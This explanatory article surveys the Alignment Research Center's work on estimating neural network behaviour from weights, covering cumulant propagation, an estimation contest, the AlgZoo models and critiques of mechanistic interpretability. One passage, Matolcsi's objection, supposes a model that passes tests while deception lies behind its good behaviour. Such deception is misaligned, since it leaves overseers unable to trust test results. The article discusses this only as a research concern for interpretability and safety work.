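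Two different neurons in a network of width n typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so terms with higher powers of it can be dropped when the network is wide. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore handle terms separately when the same neuron appears in them more than once. They also track one extra number when K is odd. Without these two adjustments, the error stays the same however wide the network is.

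For a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), a factor of n longer, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The proof requires ε to be at most about 1/n and covers only polynomial activation functions. Wu and colleagues think the proof can be extended to other activation functions, such as the ReLU.

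They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

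The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

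This is good evidence that reading the weights can be far more efficient than querying the network. But the method works because the weights are random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step, updating the estimator as training changes the weights, is still missing. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants can become very important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track.

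One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works quite as stated, because of an obstacle from cryptography. A network could apply a one-way function to its own weights and use the result in later layers. The structure that matters might then be in the result, while the weights look random. One-way functions are easy to compute in the forward direction, so an estimator that has the weights can compute the result, and the advice could describe that instead. This network is hypothetical, though, and the difficulties with actual networks have been more ordinary.

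### Depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network of width n with L hidden layers, tracking up to order K gives a squared error of at most a constant times (L/n)^K, relative to the variance of a single run. At width 256, L/n is 1/64 with four layers and 1/8 with 32. Ignoring the constants, tracking one more order therefore reduces the squared error 64-fold in the shallow network but only eightfold in the deep one. Each extra order also multiplies the running time by about 256, and using that time for more sampling would reduce sampling's squared error by the same factor. In deep networks, higher orders therefore soon stop being worth the extra running time.

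In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to do better. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed any method but said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first scored phase used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

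*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, describes some obstacles. Third-order cumulant propagation beat sampling 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 122 gigabytes. One contestant found that an error in a layer's averages stays the same size through later layers, so the errors of all 32 layers add up. Another team found that neurons close to their thresholds tend to switch on together, and more so in deeper layers. A method that treats neurons one at a time will miss this.

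The survey relied on a language model to digest the entries, and the contestants at the top of the leaderboard, who may know a better method, had published nothing. But the published entries still show that approximation errors can make a white-box method fail even when the network has no structure to find.

These deep networks also do not look pseudorandom. Continuing the calculation for very wide ReLU networks without biases gives two orthogonal inputs a cosine similarity of about 0.97 after 32 layers, so a tester could recognise such a network from two queries.

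### A stronger conjecture that failed

Under the matching sampling principle, an estimator only has to do as well as sampling. ARC had hoped for slightly more, partly because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. If some mechanistic estimator always did strictly better than sampling, researchers could search for estimators that beat sampling, a purely formal goal that AI systems can work on.

The proposed test was whether an estimator's "cumulative squared error" is finite. Sampling fails because its squared error after m runs is proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, though it reaches only about 14 after a million terms. An estimator whose squared error falls slightly faster, such as 1/(m·(log m)²), has a finite total.

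*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that several estimators pass this test, including one for the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and ARC verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. In the counterexample, a state passes through many layers of independent random maps, and the output is a bit that depends on the final state.

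Of the obstacles ARC has reported, this one most closely resembles the barriers. The disproof concerns estimators that can only query the random maps, and extending it to ordinary programs may require a computational hardness assumption. Hilton and colleagues are confident that it is a fundamental obstacle to always beating sampling, but they say it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle and treat it as only a small reason to doubt the principle.

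The test would have been an imperfect way to tell whether a method is mechanistic anyway. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often pass it too, even though they generalise from a sample. ARC now thinks it was a strategic mistake to spend about a person-year on the conjecture, because it should have expected AI systems to settle such a formal problem soon.

### A network with 432 parameters

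Trained networks are harder to explain, even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These models read one number at a time and use a ReLU to update a small memory of d neurons at each step.

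| Memory neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Partial |

The hand-built version of the smallest model shows what a full explanation looks like. For a sequence x0, x1, its two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which always equals x1 − x0, and the score for the second position is x0 − x1. With the sequence 3, 1, the scores are −2 and 2, so the model correctly picks the second position.

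The trained version does almost the same thing. Its scores are piecewise linear in the inputs, with only six regions to check. In four of them the model is always right. In the other two, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, which accounts for the error rate of 1 in 13,000. Finding an error rate that low by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter model. For the 432-parameter model, it looked for neurons with a recognisable role. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Several others use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to compute the maximum of all the numbers except one.

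These "leave-one-out" maxima are enough to solve the task. For the sequence 3, 7, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 7, 5 and 7. The smallest maximum, 5, is the second-largest number in the sequence, and its place in the list of maxima is the position of the largest number. ARC used this idea to build its 22-neuron model by hand, but it has identified the roles of only five of the trained model's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the small errors in approximate descriptions become more serious for more complicated neurons.

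ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. This is a demanding standard because ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling's efficiency a major research breakthrough.

None of the barriers explains why this is difficult. The training task is public, the function is easy to learn, and nobody obfuscated the weights. The hardness of circuit discovery isn't the reason either, because 16 neurons have only 65,536 subsets and a computer could test them all. If anything, the difficulty resembles that of derandomization, where sampling works well but nobody knows how to replace it with a calculation.

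In August 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that, when it comes to explaining networks, "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". That sounds more pessimistic than ARC's account of the two smaller models, probably because researchers analysed those by hand, whereas Christiano wants a method that can scale to frontier models by using more computation. He also doubts that any other approach to mechanistic interpretability can handle the AlgZoo models.

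A commenter on *Returning to ARC* disagreed, describing a private tool that computes the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights. The reported result, 0.953019, matches a sampled estimate to all six digits, which is a reason for doubt because sampled estimates have random error. Unless the sample contained more than about 100 billion inputs, such close agreement suggests that the tool's figure came from the same inputs.

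### How much of a language model is unexplained?

No published work appears to give a single figure for the share of a language model's behaviour that circuit research leaves unexplained. The closest figures come from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. In 2025 its researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They draw the graphs from a replacement model, which in *Circuit Tracing* produced the same output as the original model in about half of cases.

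So roughly three quarters of those prompts had no satisfying explanation. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so this isn't a share of all behaviour. Newer methods, such as the graphs that cover attention, may do better.

By ARC's standard, nearly everything is unexplained. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. This rate is easy to measure, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works.

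### Facts with no reason inside the network

Language models learn facts from data, which raises a problem that AlgZoo avoids. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks this problem is where the whole programme is most likely to fail. Since leaving, he has estimated the chance that ARC's ambitious plan works at about zero.

GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about American history, and an explanation of the network has to take such facts as given. But if it may take any regularity in the data as given, it could also accept that "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to". It would then explain the test results but miss any deception behind them. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate this kind of regularity from facts like Obama's name.

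He also asked how an automated search would decide what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. A search that rewards better explanations could use up its whole budget working out physics that the model never learned, before it reached anything relevant to safety. A search that ignores such connections needs another way to identify the ones that matter. ARC had considered working backwards from a reliable detector of catastrophes, but Matolcsi said ARC had no plan for doing this.

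Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC used to expect that some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, would count as unexplained regularities. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of winning. Only facts about an unknown source of data may be learned from examples.

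Christiano uses simplicity to separate harmless facts from dangerous ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts about the data would not assume it.

Christiano says ARC no longer needs to choose what deserves explanation. It wants one explanation, roughly the same size as the network, that covers all the structure the network learned and helps with any typical question about it. The explanation leaves out details with no structure behind them. The estimator handles those by using more computation when someone wants a more precise answer. Christiano accepts that ARC must still choose which facts to learn about the outside world, such as whether a calculator that the model uses gives correct results.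 He would learn whatever is needed to predict the model's performance on its training data.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a simple example in which knowledge of the inputs can be separated from knowledge of the network. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with known variance 1 and an unknown average, which is in fact 0, and a network outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. This happens about 1.35 times in a thousand. Estimating that probability by counting such events among 1,000 examples typically gives a relative error of about 86%. Using the same examples to estimate the average, and then calculating the probability from the network's rule, reduces the error to about 10%. The improvement depends on the inputs being Gaussian. For text, nobody knows the right family of distributions, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

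Christiano's replies make the programme more ambitious, as he acknowledges, but also clearer and easier to test. In AlgZoo, the models' inputs are random numbers from a known distribution, so there are no facts about the world to learn and nothing to exclude. ARC can't yet explain these models, so Matolcsi's objections, even if correct, are not what has stopped it so far.

### Too complex for a short account?

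Some critics think the search for mechanisms is itself a mistake. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. It argues that if such a short explanation were possible, the model could probably be much smaller. Any summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

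The commentary supports this with past results from the field. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components responsible for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the task's format changed slightly, the components no longer performed as well. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a small number of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The commentary recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, as scientists do with other complex systems.

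This is a strong objection to hoping for a complete explanation that people can read. It has less force against partial explanations, since a paragraph can correctly describe how a model closes a quotation mark without describing the rest of the model. It doesn't apply directly to ARC's explanations, which may be as long as the network and needn't be readable. The argument that a short explanation implies a smaller model also overlooks that a short description can be too slow to use as a model. For example, AlphaZero's training program and random seed are a short description of its weights, but running the program takes far too long for it to replace them.

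Size can't be the whole problem either. All the weights of the 432-parameter model fit on a printed page, and ARC still can't explain why the model is right 95.3% of the time.
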